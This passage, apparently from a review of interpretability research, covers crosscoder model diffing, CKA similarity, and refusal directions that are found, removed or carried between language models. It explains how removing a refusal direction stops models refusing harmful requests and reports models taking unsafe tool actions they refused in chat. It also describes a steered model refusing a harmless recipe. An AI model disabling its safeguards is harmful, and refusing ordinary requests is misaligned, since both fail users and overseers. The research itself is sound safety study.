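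Attaching each of the four left-out models took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU, compared with about four hours for the full four-model run. Labelling is probably where more effort is saved. The new encoder and decoder have as many parameters as an ordinary autoencoder of the same width, but the feature descriptions and any analysis built on them already exist. These results are the most direct evidence so far that work on features in older models can carry over to a new one, but they cover only English text, models of up to 2 billion parameters and, for the main results, a single layer about 85% of the way through each model. A frozen dictionary also has no spare entries for concepts that only the new model has.

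### Crosscoders and the search for differences

A new model's unfamiliar features may matter more to a safety researcher than its familiar ones. Model diffing is the search for such differences by comparing the internals of two models, and its standard tool is the crosscoder, an autoencoder that uses one dictionary for both. In a crosscoder, latent i has a single activity but two decoder vectors, dᵢᴬ for model A and dᵢᴮ for model B. Researchers judge how far it belongs to model A by the relative lengths of the two:

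R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A latent with a value near 1 contributes only to model A, one with a value near 0 contributes only to model B, and one with a value of 0.5 contributes equally to both.

Crosscoders are biased towards shared latents because only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and one that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B and found that even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

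Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Of its 131,072 latents, 5% can contribute only to model A, 5% only to model B, and 90% to both. In simulated data with 102 concepts that only one model had, this design recovered more of them than a standard crosscoder, but it wrongly labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They accept these errors because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

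Before looking for differences, they tested whether the shared part of the dictionary really lined up the two models. They took persona vectors, which are directions that make a model act in a certain way, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama. To translate a vector v, they found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity:

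translated v = Σᵢ cos(v, dᵢᴬ) dᵢᴮ / Σᵢ cos(v, dᵢᴬ)

None of the three vectors had a similarity above 0.38 with any single latent, so the translation did not simply match each vector to one latent. Qwen steered with the translated sycophancy vector gave replies much like those of Llama steered with the original. The evidence is mainly a comparison of sample replies, but it suggests that the shared latents capture directions nobody designed them to capture.

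Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when steered towards this latent and a more truthful answer when steered away from it. Narrower latents covered the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts, steering with each of the two main latents strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

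They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had an exclusive latent that made it say it was ChatGPT, and another for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When they turned up the copyright latent, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made them up. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about this difference beforehand, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political ones. The DeepSeek model had its own latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but this is only a partial replication because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

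To check that a latent was exclusive to one model, they used a linear map to transfer its direction to the other model, steered both models along it, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the results were. The political, identity and copyright latents all got the highest exclusivity score. But the test can't show that the other model lacks the concept. For example, Llama may well represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but not along a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

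Most latents in the reserved sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screening step, followed by steering tests. The results also varied between training runs. In five runs with different seeds or shares of reserved latents, the main Chinese Communist Party latent appeared every time, the American exceptionalism latent four times, and the narrower political ones two or three times. Two models may therefore differ in a feature even if one run does not list it.

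## Similarity of whole representations

Comparisons of heads and latents cover only the parts of a model that researchers have identified. Researchers can also compare all of a layer's activations at once by running the same inputs through two models and computing a single score for how similarly the models arrange those inputs. They don't need to know what any part of either model does, so they can compare dozens of models with little effort.

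### Centred kernel alignment

The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Put model A's activations in a table X, with one row per input and one column per dimension, and model B's activations on the same inputs in a table Y. Subtract each column's average from it. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

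YᵀX has one entry for each pairing of a dimension in A with a dimension in B. The entry is large if the two dimensions rise and fall together across the inputs. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose three tiny models process four words:

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| dog | (2, −1) | 1 | −1 |
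| car | (−2, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| bus | (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 |

For A and B, YᵀX is (8, 0), so the top of the fraction is 64. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives √(16² + 4²), or about 16.5, and YᵀY is 4. The CKA is 64 / (16.5 × 4), or 0.97, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though B does not distinguish a cat from a dog. For A and C, the top is 16 and the CKA is 0.24, even though A fully contains the one distinction in C.

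CKA ignores rotations of the activation space and uniform changes of scale, which is useful because a model's axes are arbitrary. But it gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, so it can miss directions along which they vary little. It also doesn't measure how later layers use the activations.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted high-variance directions to count for more, because networks trained from different starting weights tend to share them. They found that CKA could match the layers of such networks, even when their widths differed. Networks trained on different image datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones.

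### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality. They expected this even of models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. They also suggested that the next generation of larger, better models would be even more alike. If so, findings about model internals should carry over more easily with each generation.

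Huh and colleagues proposed three causes. First, general models have fewer options, because their representations must work for many tasks. Second, if a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to find it. Third, neural networks favour simple solutions, and they expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

They also showed mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world of separate events. Some models learn by telling apart things that occur close together from things paired at random. With enough data, the similarity that such a model assigns to events a and b approaches, up to a constant,

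log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This value is how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the value is the same for pictures and captions, so both kinds of model have the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and next-token prediction differs from the training assumed in the proof, so the proof illustrates the idea but does not establish it for language models.

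Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared language models with vision models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to the picture's caption. The score was the average share of the ten captions that belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether that indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

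### The challenges of 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for two reasons unrelated to convergence. First, their activation vectors have more dimensions. With n inputs and d dimensions, two unrelated tables of random numbers have a CKA of roughly d / (n + d), which is close to 1 when d is much larger than n. Second, larger models have more layers. Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and with more pairs, the best score is higher by chance.

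To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recomputed the best match each time. They counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The correlation between CKA and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the distances between those inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly reports that only about 5% of the agreement remained when the similarity values themselves had to match closely.

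Even the shared neighbours may reflect only broad categories. With the original 1,024 pictures, the nearest match for a car may be any other car. In a larger collection, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million and found that the share of matching neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The share stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) had argued that vision and language models also share subtle distinctions. Koepke and colleagues did find that longer captions improved the match, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

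Two other papers object to the hypothesis on philosophical grounds. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that covariance-based methods such as CKA cannot determine what a representation is about. Olah and colleagues had the same worry about using correlation to tell fur detectors from dog detectors.

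Most of this dispute is about comparisons between image and text models, and language models resemble one another far more closely. When Koepke and colleagues compared models trained on the same kind of data, 35% to 62% of neighbours still matched in the larger collections. They also used six language models from different families to rank the distances between descriptions of pictures in the same category, such as one breed of dog. The models' rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another. Two language models can therefore have very similar representations even if the Platonic hypothesis is false.

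### Sixteen models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They used 16 chat models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and commonsense completion of a passage. They recorded each layer's activations at the last token of the problem, before the model began its answer. Most of their results are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

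They divided each model's layers into two stages. To find the boundary, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, at each layer to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer where the probe beat chance as the point of decision. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

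This definition of a decision is questionable because a probe might beat chance by detecting that a problem is long or comes from a hard benchmark, well before the model has computed an answer. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep layers, and they do not explain how the deep-layer figure fits with the 0.274 after the decision.

They also found that the models' representations were more alike on problems the models failed. The CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Among four models without chat training, the CKA was 0.962 on problems that none solved and 0.827 on those that all solved.

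The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, but the difference for commonsense was only 0.007. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. This is speculative, and researchers still disagree about whether even one-layer networks trained on modular addition all use the same method.

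For the other subjects, they propose that attention spreads more evenly over the text of harder problems, so different models average much the same input. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on harder problems (absolute correlations of 0.41 to 0.48), but they did not test whether diffuse attention causes the similarity.

These are also raw CKA scores on few inputs, which inflates them. Gemma-1-2B, one of the models, has activation vectors of 2,048 numbers, and random vectors of that length would have a CKA of about 0.91 on 201 problems. The inflation is probably smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, but it still makes a score of 0.897 hard to interpret alone. The difference between hard and easy problems is more trustworthy, because the two groups are similar in size and a comparison of nearest neighbours also gave a higher score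 for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584).

### Shared information that has little effect

Third, they found that probes trained on one model predicted whether another model would be correct with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probes added only about three percentage points. The probes did beat that baseline in 78 of 91 pairs.

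Usama and Chang then removed the directions that best predicted correctness and checked whether the models' answers changed. Only 1.5% did, but just five problems had been solved by all 14 models, which left little to test on. In a test of eight models on the 224 easier problems, 5.5% of answers changed. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it.

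The result isn't very surprising, because a signal that a problem is hard can predict whether a model will answer correctly without helping to produce the answer. In that case, removing the signal would change few answers. Models can share such a signal because problems that are hard for one model are often hard for another. The result shows that shared information can have little effect on behaviour, but not that the rest of what the models share is equally unimportant.

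### Untrained models are more alike

Usama and Chang found that models with random weights scored as more similar to each other than trained models did, which limits this kind of evidence more than any other result. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The overlap in nearest neighbours, which vector length affects much less, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435).

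An untrained transformer still passes information about its input from layer to layer. Two problems that share many words can therefore produce similar activations, and the same may happen in another untrained transformer. Usama and Chang attribute the high score to design features that all the models share, such as the residual stream, and conclude that training makes models less alike.

The shuffling test that Gröger and colleagues used would not remove this kind of similarity. Shuffling estimates the score expected for unrelated sets of activations, but the activations of two untrained models are related because both models process the same text. To measure how much similarity comes from learning, researchers also need to compare untrained versions of the same models.

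The baseline does not show that trained models have learned nothing in common. CKA combines similarities and differences in one number, so two models could both learn induction, for example, but develop enough differences elsewhere to lower their overall similarity.

### Early layers and late layers

Usama and Chang infer from the drop in CKA that findings about input processing, such as induction heads, should apply across architectures, while findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably will not. Some independent evidence supports the inference about input processing. Induction appears in many architectures, and the early layers of vision networks are more similar across datasets than the later layers are.

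But models with similar early representations can still use different circuits. Xu found that Pythia depended heavily on previous-token heads for the John-and-Mary task, while OLMo and OLMoE did not.

There is stronger evidence against the second part. Ognev and colleagues matched latents at a late layer across models from different developers, and Gurnee and colleagues found token-suppressing neurons in the last layers of both GPT-2 and Pythia. These results show that findings about late layers can apply to other models, although these latents and neurons are not reasoning circuits.

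Usama and Chang did not compare any particular reasoning circuit between models, and they took all their activations from before the first word of the answer. When a model solves a mathematics problem in several steps, much of the computation happens while it writes those steps. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning is similar, at any depth.

### A mislabelled comparison of attention heads

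Usama and Chang give another reason to doubt that findings transfer. Models with ordinary attention seemed to depend more on single heads than models with grouped-query attention, where heads share keys and values. They removed individual heads at three depths in six models and recorded the largest share of 30 correct answers that removing any one head changed. The table compares their labels with the models' documented designs.

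| Model | Their label | Documented design | Largest share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ordinary | grouped-query | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | ordinary | not checked here | 46.7% |
| Gemma-1-2B | ordinary | one shared set for all heads | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ordinary | grouped-query | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | grouped-query | grouped-query | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | grouped-query | not checked here | 20.0% |

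The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 12 query heads for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16 for the 3-billion-parameter model, and two sets of keys and values for both. Qwen's model card for the smaller model gives the same numbers, and Venkatesh also describes the Qwen2.5 models as grouped-query. Google's *Gemma explained* confirms that Gemma-2-2B is grouped-query too, with eight query heads and four sets of keys and values.

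At least three of the four models labelled as ordinary therefore share keys and values. If the other two labels are right, the models that share them had both the smallest effect (20%) and the largest (63.3%), and the only model that doesn't had an effect of 46.7%. The experiment gives no reason to think that findings from ordinary attention will fail in grouped-query models, but it doesn't clearly support Venkatesh's opposite view either.

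### What a similarity score can show about a mechanism

A high CKA does not show that two models share a mechanism, or even that either has it. Untrained models have no induction heads, yet their average score was 0.864. Models that share a mechanism can also have a low CKA, because the mechanism may use only a few directions that contribute little to the total. In the four-word example, the distinction between cat and dog made up a fifth of model A's variance, yet leaving it out lowered the score by only 0.03.

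Researchers can learn more about a mechanism from similarity scores when they control what varies, as Sun and Toneva did, but that requires knowing roughly where the circuit is.

CKA is more useful for choosing which layers of a new model to test first. It can match layers between networks of different widths, so a researcher with a finding from layer 6 of an old model could use it to look for similar layers in a new one. Comparing the scores with those from untrained copies of both models would help show whether the match reflects anything the models learned.

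## Finding the refusal direction afresh in each model

A direction linked to one behaviour is easier to test than a whole layer, because researchers can change it and see whether the behaviour changes. The refusal direction is the one they have rebuilt most often. Some researchers use a learned map to transfer the vector from one model to another, and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) does this even for models that are not transformers. Most repeat the procedure in each model to get a new vector. They have now done this in more than 30 chat models, and the results agree less than the early ones did.

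### The definition and the two tests

The recipe computes the refusal direction at one layer and one position in the prompt:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

If the stream had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 1) and (1, 1), r would be (4, 0). The first number in the stream would then show how strongly the model represents whatever separates the two sets. This difference might not be refusal, since harmful requests may also differ from harmless ones in topic or wording.

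To test whether the direction can produce refusals, researchers add it to the model's activations on harmless requests and count the refusals. They also remove it on harmful requests and count again, to see whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. As a control, they use random directions of the same length, because any large enough disturbance may change a model's answers.

### Thirteen models in 2024

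In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that passed both tests. Removing it stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

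How Arditi and colleagues chose a direction in each model matters for later disagreements. A model has many layers, so the subtraction gives many candidate vectors. They chose among these by measuring their effects, and rejected candidates whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on harmless requests. Their result therefore shows that each of the 13 models has at least one direction that controls refusal, but not that every difference of averages does.

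"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" warns that its finding might not hold in larger or later models. It uses the name "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does, and allows that the vector might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

### A cleaner contrast in newer models

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested a variant of the recipe on eight models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, plus Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Phi-4-mini. They compared words instead of requests. They made two versions of each of 96 prompts, one with a harm word such as "bomb" added and one with a neutral word of similar length such as "garden", and averaged the difference in activations over 24 such word pairs. Because the same request appears in both versions, its topic cancels out.

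In all eight models, adding the model's own refusal direction increased refusal and subtracting it reduced refusal, but the size of the effect varied widely. Adding it raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, while random directions of the same size raised it by at most 2 points. When a harm word had been added to the prompt, subtracting the direction undid 41% of the word's effect in Llama and 92% in Phi and the smallest Qwen.

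Zhang and colleagues also measured how far individual words push each model along its refusal direction. They ranked 71,583 words for Qwen3.5-4B and compared this ranking with those of the other seven models. The correlations ranged from 0.36 for Phi to 0.76 for another Qwen3.5 model. In five of the seven, the model's own ranking predicted which words would change its refusals better than Qwen3.5-4B's ranking did. To find out which harmless requests a new model will wrongly refuse, a developer can therefore reuse the method but has to rank the words again.

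The method for finding the refusal direction also needs adjusting between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found the direction again in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but read it at a different position in the prompt in each model. It checked both directions by adding and removing them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared older and newer releases from several developers and found no uniform trend in how much refusal remains after the direction is removed.

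### Opposite effects in models that use tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) got much less consistent results in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses it when it can act through tools, for example by placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record. They wrote 2,304 prompts, presenting each request once as plain chat and twice with tools available. With ordinary tool prompts, models took an unsafe action on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat.

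They then used the chat prompts to compute a refusal direction for each of five models. The table shows how often each model refused before and after they changed the direction.

| Model | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 0% → 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 1% → 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 0% → 33% |
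| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 0% → 1% |

Only Command R and Llama responded as expected to both adding and removing the refusal direction, and half of Command R's answers were incoherent after the addition. In Qwen, adding and removing the direction both increased refusals, which suggests that removing it disturbed something else. Gemma's answers became incoherent after a plain removal, so its figure comes from an adjusted version of the direction.

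The way Gupta and colleagues chose their directions is a more likely explanation for these results than a different refusal mechanism in Qwen and Gemma. In each model, they used the direction from the layer where the two averages were furthest apart, whereas the original study chose directions by their effect. The original study also checked that removing a direction hardly changed the output on harmless requests. Only Command R's direction passed this check, and removing Gemma's changed the output by more than a hundred times the limit. In Qwen and Llama, directions from other layers would have passed. Zhang and colleagues also saw the usual effects in newer Qwen and Gemma models.

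For Mistral and Gemma 3, though, none of the layers that Gupta and colleagues searched passed the check. They looked at only one position in the prompt, so a suitable direction may exist elsewhere. For now, these two models are the clearest cases of the recipe giving an unusable vector.

The refusal direction's activation predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models, with lower activation indicating that an unsafe call was more likely. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.76 to 0.86, which means that a randomly chosen unsafe case had lower activation than a randomly chosen safe one 76% to 86% of the time. In every model except Llama, the direction was also less active when tools were available than in chat.

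Restoring the refusal direction's activity to the chat level prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe tool calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no tool call at all rather than a safe one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction is useful for monitoring but too blunt for control. The monitoring conclusion is the more secure of the two because it doesn't depend on the direction having passed the removal test.

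### One direction or several

Models refuse for many reasons, and the original study grouped all kinds of harm together. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals involving hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

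Adding almost any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect in Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The models refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction, with one making the model stress that it was not human, for example, and another making it talk about safety.

Removing a direction had a more selective effect. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Results from sparse autoencoders may explain this, since a small core of latents was active in all 11 kinds of refusal and a larger number were specific to one or a few kinds.

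*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two earlier results that also complicate the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising that a request is harmful and for refusing it, so a model may answer a request that it still represents as harmful.

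Prompts that trigger different kinds of refusal usually differ in topic too, which could make the refusal directions look more distinct than they are. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something real but sensitive. The other two are close variants that the model should answer.

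One study compared the direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge with the direction for safety refusals in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with and without extra refusal training. Their similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. But in all six models, a classifier trained on safety refusals was better at recognising refusals due to lack of knowledge (80% to 86% accuracy) than a classifier trained on the latter was at recognising safety refusals (58% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing). Features specific to each kind of refusal became prominent only in the last layers.

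The effects on behaviour were less uniform. Adding either direction generally raised refusals, but the increase was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a direction for refusing unknown facts in small models from the same three families. This direction had a causal effect in Qwen and Gemma, but Llama 3.2 3B already refused so often that only 12 questions were left for the test.

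The word "single" in the original title is therefore accurate about controlling refusal, since one direction is enough to make these models refuse more, but not about how the models represent their reasons for refusing.

### Refusal across languages

The recipe can also fail within one model if it rarely refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested 14 languages and reported that a direction found in any language where a model reliably refuses also works in the others. The transfer was weaker in Yoruba, the only one of the 14 that clearly lacks resources for language technology.

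In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The model refused about 95% of harmful requests in English and 75% in Belarusian, but only 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. Removing a direction can't reduce refusals by much where a model rarely refuses, so Ivanova calculated the share of each language's refusals that the removal eliminated.

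By this measure, the English and Belarusian directions carried over to most of the languages, where removing them eliminated 56% to 100% of refusals. The exception was the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, where removing it eliminated 13%. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had almost no useful effect in either Bashkir or Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction raised refusals in Bashkir from 12% to 28%.

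Ivanova concludes that directions from these two languages do not work on any target, but in her results, removing the Tajik direction lowered refusals in Belarusian from 76% to 28%, a relative drop of 63%. It is safer to call such directions unreliable.

She also found that the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests overlapped much more in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, so the difference between the averages may have little to do with refusal in those languages. The same problem could arise in a new model with weak safety training, so a researcher should check how often it refuses before looking for the direction.

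### Models that reason before they answer

The 13 original models answered immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which allows more computation before they refuse or comply. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on activations at the first token of reasoning to look for whether the model would refuse. They did this for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, with a probe for each model.

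The probe separated eventual refusals from eventual answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. A control that used only the text of that first token did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations. Letting the models reason left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly continues a course the model has already taken.

A probe can show that a signal exists, but not what would happen if the signal changed. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a change in one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Changing the activations along the refusal direction had a much weaker effect when the model's original reasoning was kept. The written reasoning also accounted for part of the decision by itself.

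The two results are compatible. In a normal run, the early signal and the reasoning point to the same outcome, so it is predictable from the start. Yang and colleagues made the two conflict and found that both affect the outcome. If other reasoning models work this way, a test that changes the direction but keeps the original reasoning will make their refusals look harder to change than they are, because the direction has much more influence when the model generates new reasoning.

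The signal may also behave differently from one reasoning model to another. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in models that do badly on safety tests, a probe's refusal score drops sharply just before the answer begins. It found little or no drop in Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models.

### Moral directions and the origin of refusal

Researchers use the same subtraction to find directions for many other contrasts. These include persona vectors, such as the sycophancy vector that a crosscoder translated from Llama to Qwen, and directions for moral content. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared moral directions with refusal directions in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

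OLMo's developer publishes snapshots from throughout training, so a researcher could see when each kind of direction formed. Contrasts between moral and neutral texts gave three directions. After 1,000 steps, the space they span already had a similarity of 0.87 to its form at the end of pretraining. Chat training rotated this space once, by about 40 degrees, and then barely changed it.

For refusal, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests also gave a direction in the base model, before any chat training, but its similarity to the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. That is still above 0.07, which unrelated directions with comparable statistics would rarely exceed. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that chat training builds the refusal direction largely from scratch. If so, a new round of chat training could change the refusal direction far more than the moral directions,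 even when the base model stays the same.

Other evidence points towards an earlier origin. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse a fair number of requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. This may not conflict with the low similarity in OLMo. If many directions can control refusal, a chat model's direction may work in its base model even though the recipe yields a different one there. The pretraining run also affects which prompts a model refuses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. Prompt-by-prompt refusals correlated at 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run, but at 0.81 between models whose pretraining differed in its random seed.

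Reblitz-Richardson also tested what the decision to refuse depends on by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. In OLMo, swapping more of the moral space changed the model's moral judgements more, but it affected refusal no more than swapping a single harm direction did. Llama's refusals seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was unclear. GPT-OSS's refusals depended on harm, but its own written reasoning could shift the decision toward or away from refusal.

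The differences between model families are tentative, because only the OLMo test, which used 42 pairs of requests, was designed to settle the question. They do show how all four models can have a refusal direction while possibly refusing for different reasons.

### Control and use

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, including some that the image does not contain enough information to answer. Adding a direction computed separately for each model raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. The paper interprets this as evidence that the direction can control refusal, but not that the unmodified model uses it to represent uncertainty about an image. The same distinction between what a direction can control and what the unmodified model uses it for applies to most of these experiments.

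Removing the direction comes closer than adding it to testing what a model ordinarily uses, but the results of removal also vary the most between studies. When the recipe succeeds in one model after another, it shows that each has a readable difference between requests it tends to refuse and those it tends to answer. That makes the direction worth trying as a monitor in a new chat model. Whether it has the same causal role there remains open until researchers have chosen it by its effects and tested both adding and removing it.

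## Carrying a tool from one model to another

Researchers can translate a refusal direction from one model to another instead of computing it again in each. Because the two models' residual streams have different axes, researchers learn a map that converts one model's activations into the other's, and they can apply the same map to a tool such as the refusal direction. This could save work on each new release. It also tests universality more directly than a similarity score does, because researchers can check whether the translated tool has its usual effect in the second model.

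### From stitched networks to carried vectors

The idea grew out of model stitching. Researchers run an input through the lower layers of one network, then pass the result through a small learned map into the upper layers of a second network, which finish the computation. If the combined network still performs well, the second network can use what the first one computed. Studies in 2019 and 2021 had shown that simple maps are enough to join separately trained networks this way.

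In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used such maps to move steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some of the vectors removed a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off), and others controlled whether the model refused harmful prompts. Both kinds changed the second model's output predictably. But the researchers fitted each map on data from the task it was used for, so their results don't show whether a general-purpose map would work.

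Results for other tools were weaker. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved language-steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2. On the test for Bulgarian and English, the 2-billion-parameter model's own vector succeeded 31% of the time, while one carried over from the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 1%. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for languages that are common on the web transferred better.

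### Fitting the map

To fit a map, researchers run the same texts through both models. They put the source model's activations in a table X, with one row per text, and the target model's activations in a table Y, then subtract each column's average. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a map with millions of weights could otherwise fit a few thousand texts perfectly and still fail on new ones. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best W has an exact formula, in which I is the identity matrix:

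W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

To translate an activation, one subtracts the source model's average, multiplies by W and adds the target model's average. If a direction r is the difference between two averages, as the refusal direction is, these constants cancel and only the multiplication remains:

carried direction = rW

Nobody has to label the texts, and the two models can have different tokenizers, as they could with SharedSAE.

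### Three tools and 110 pairs

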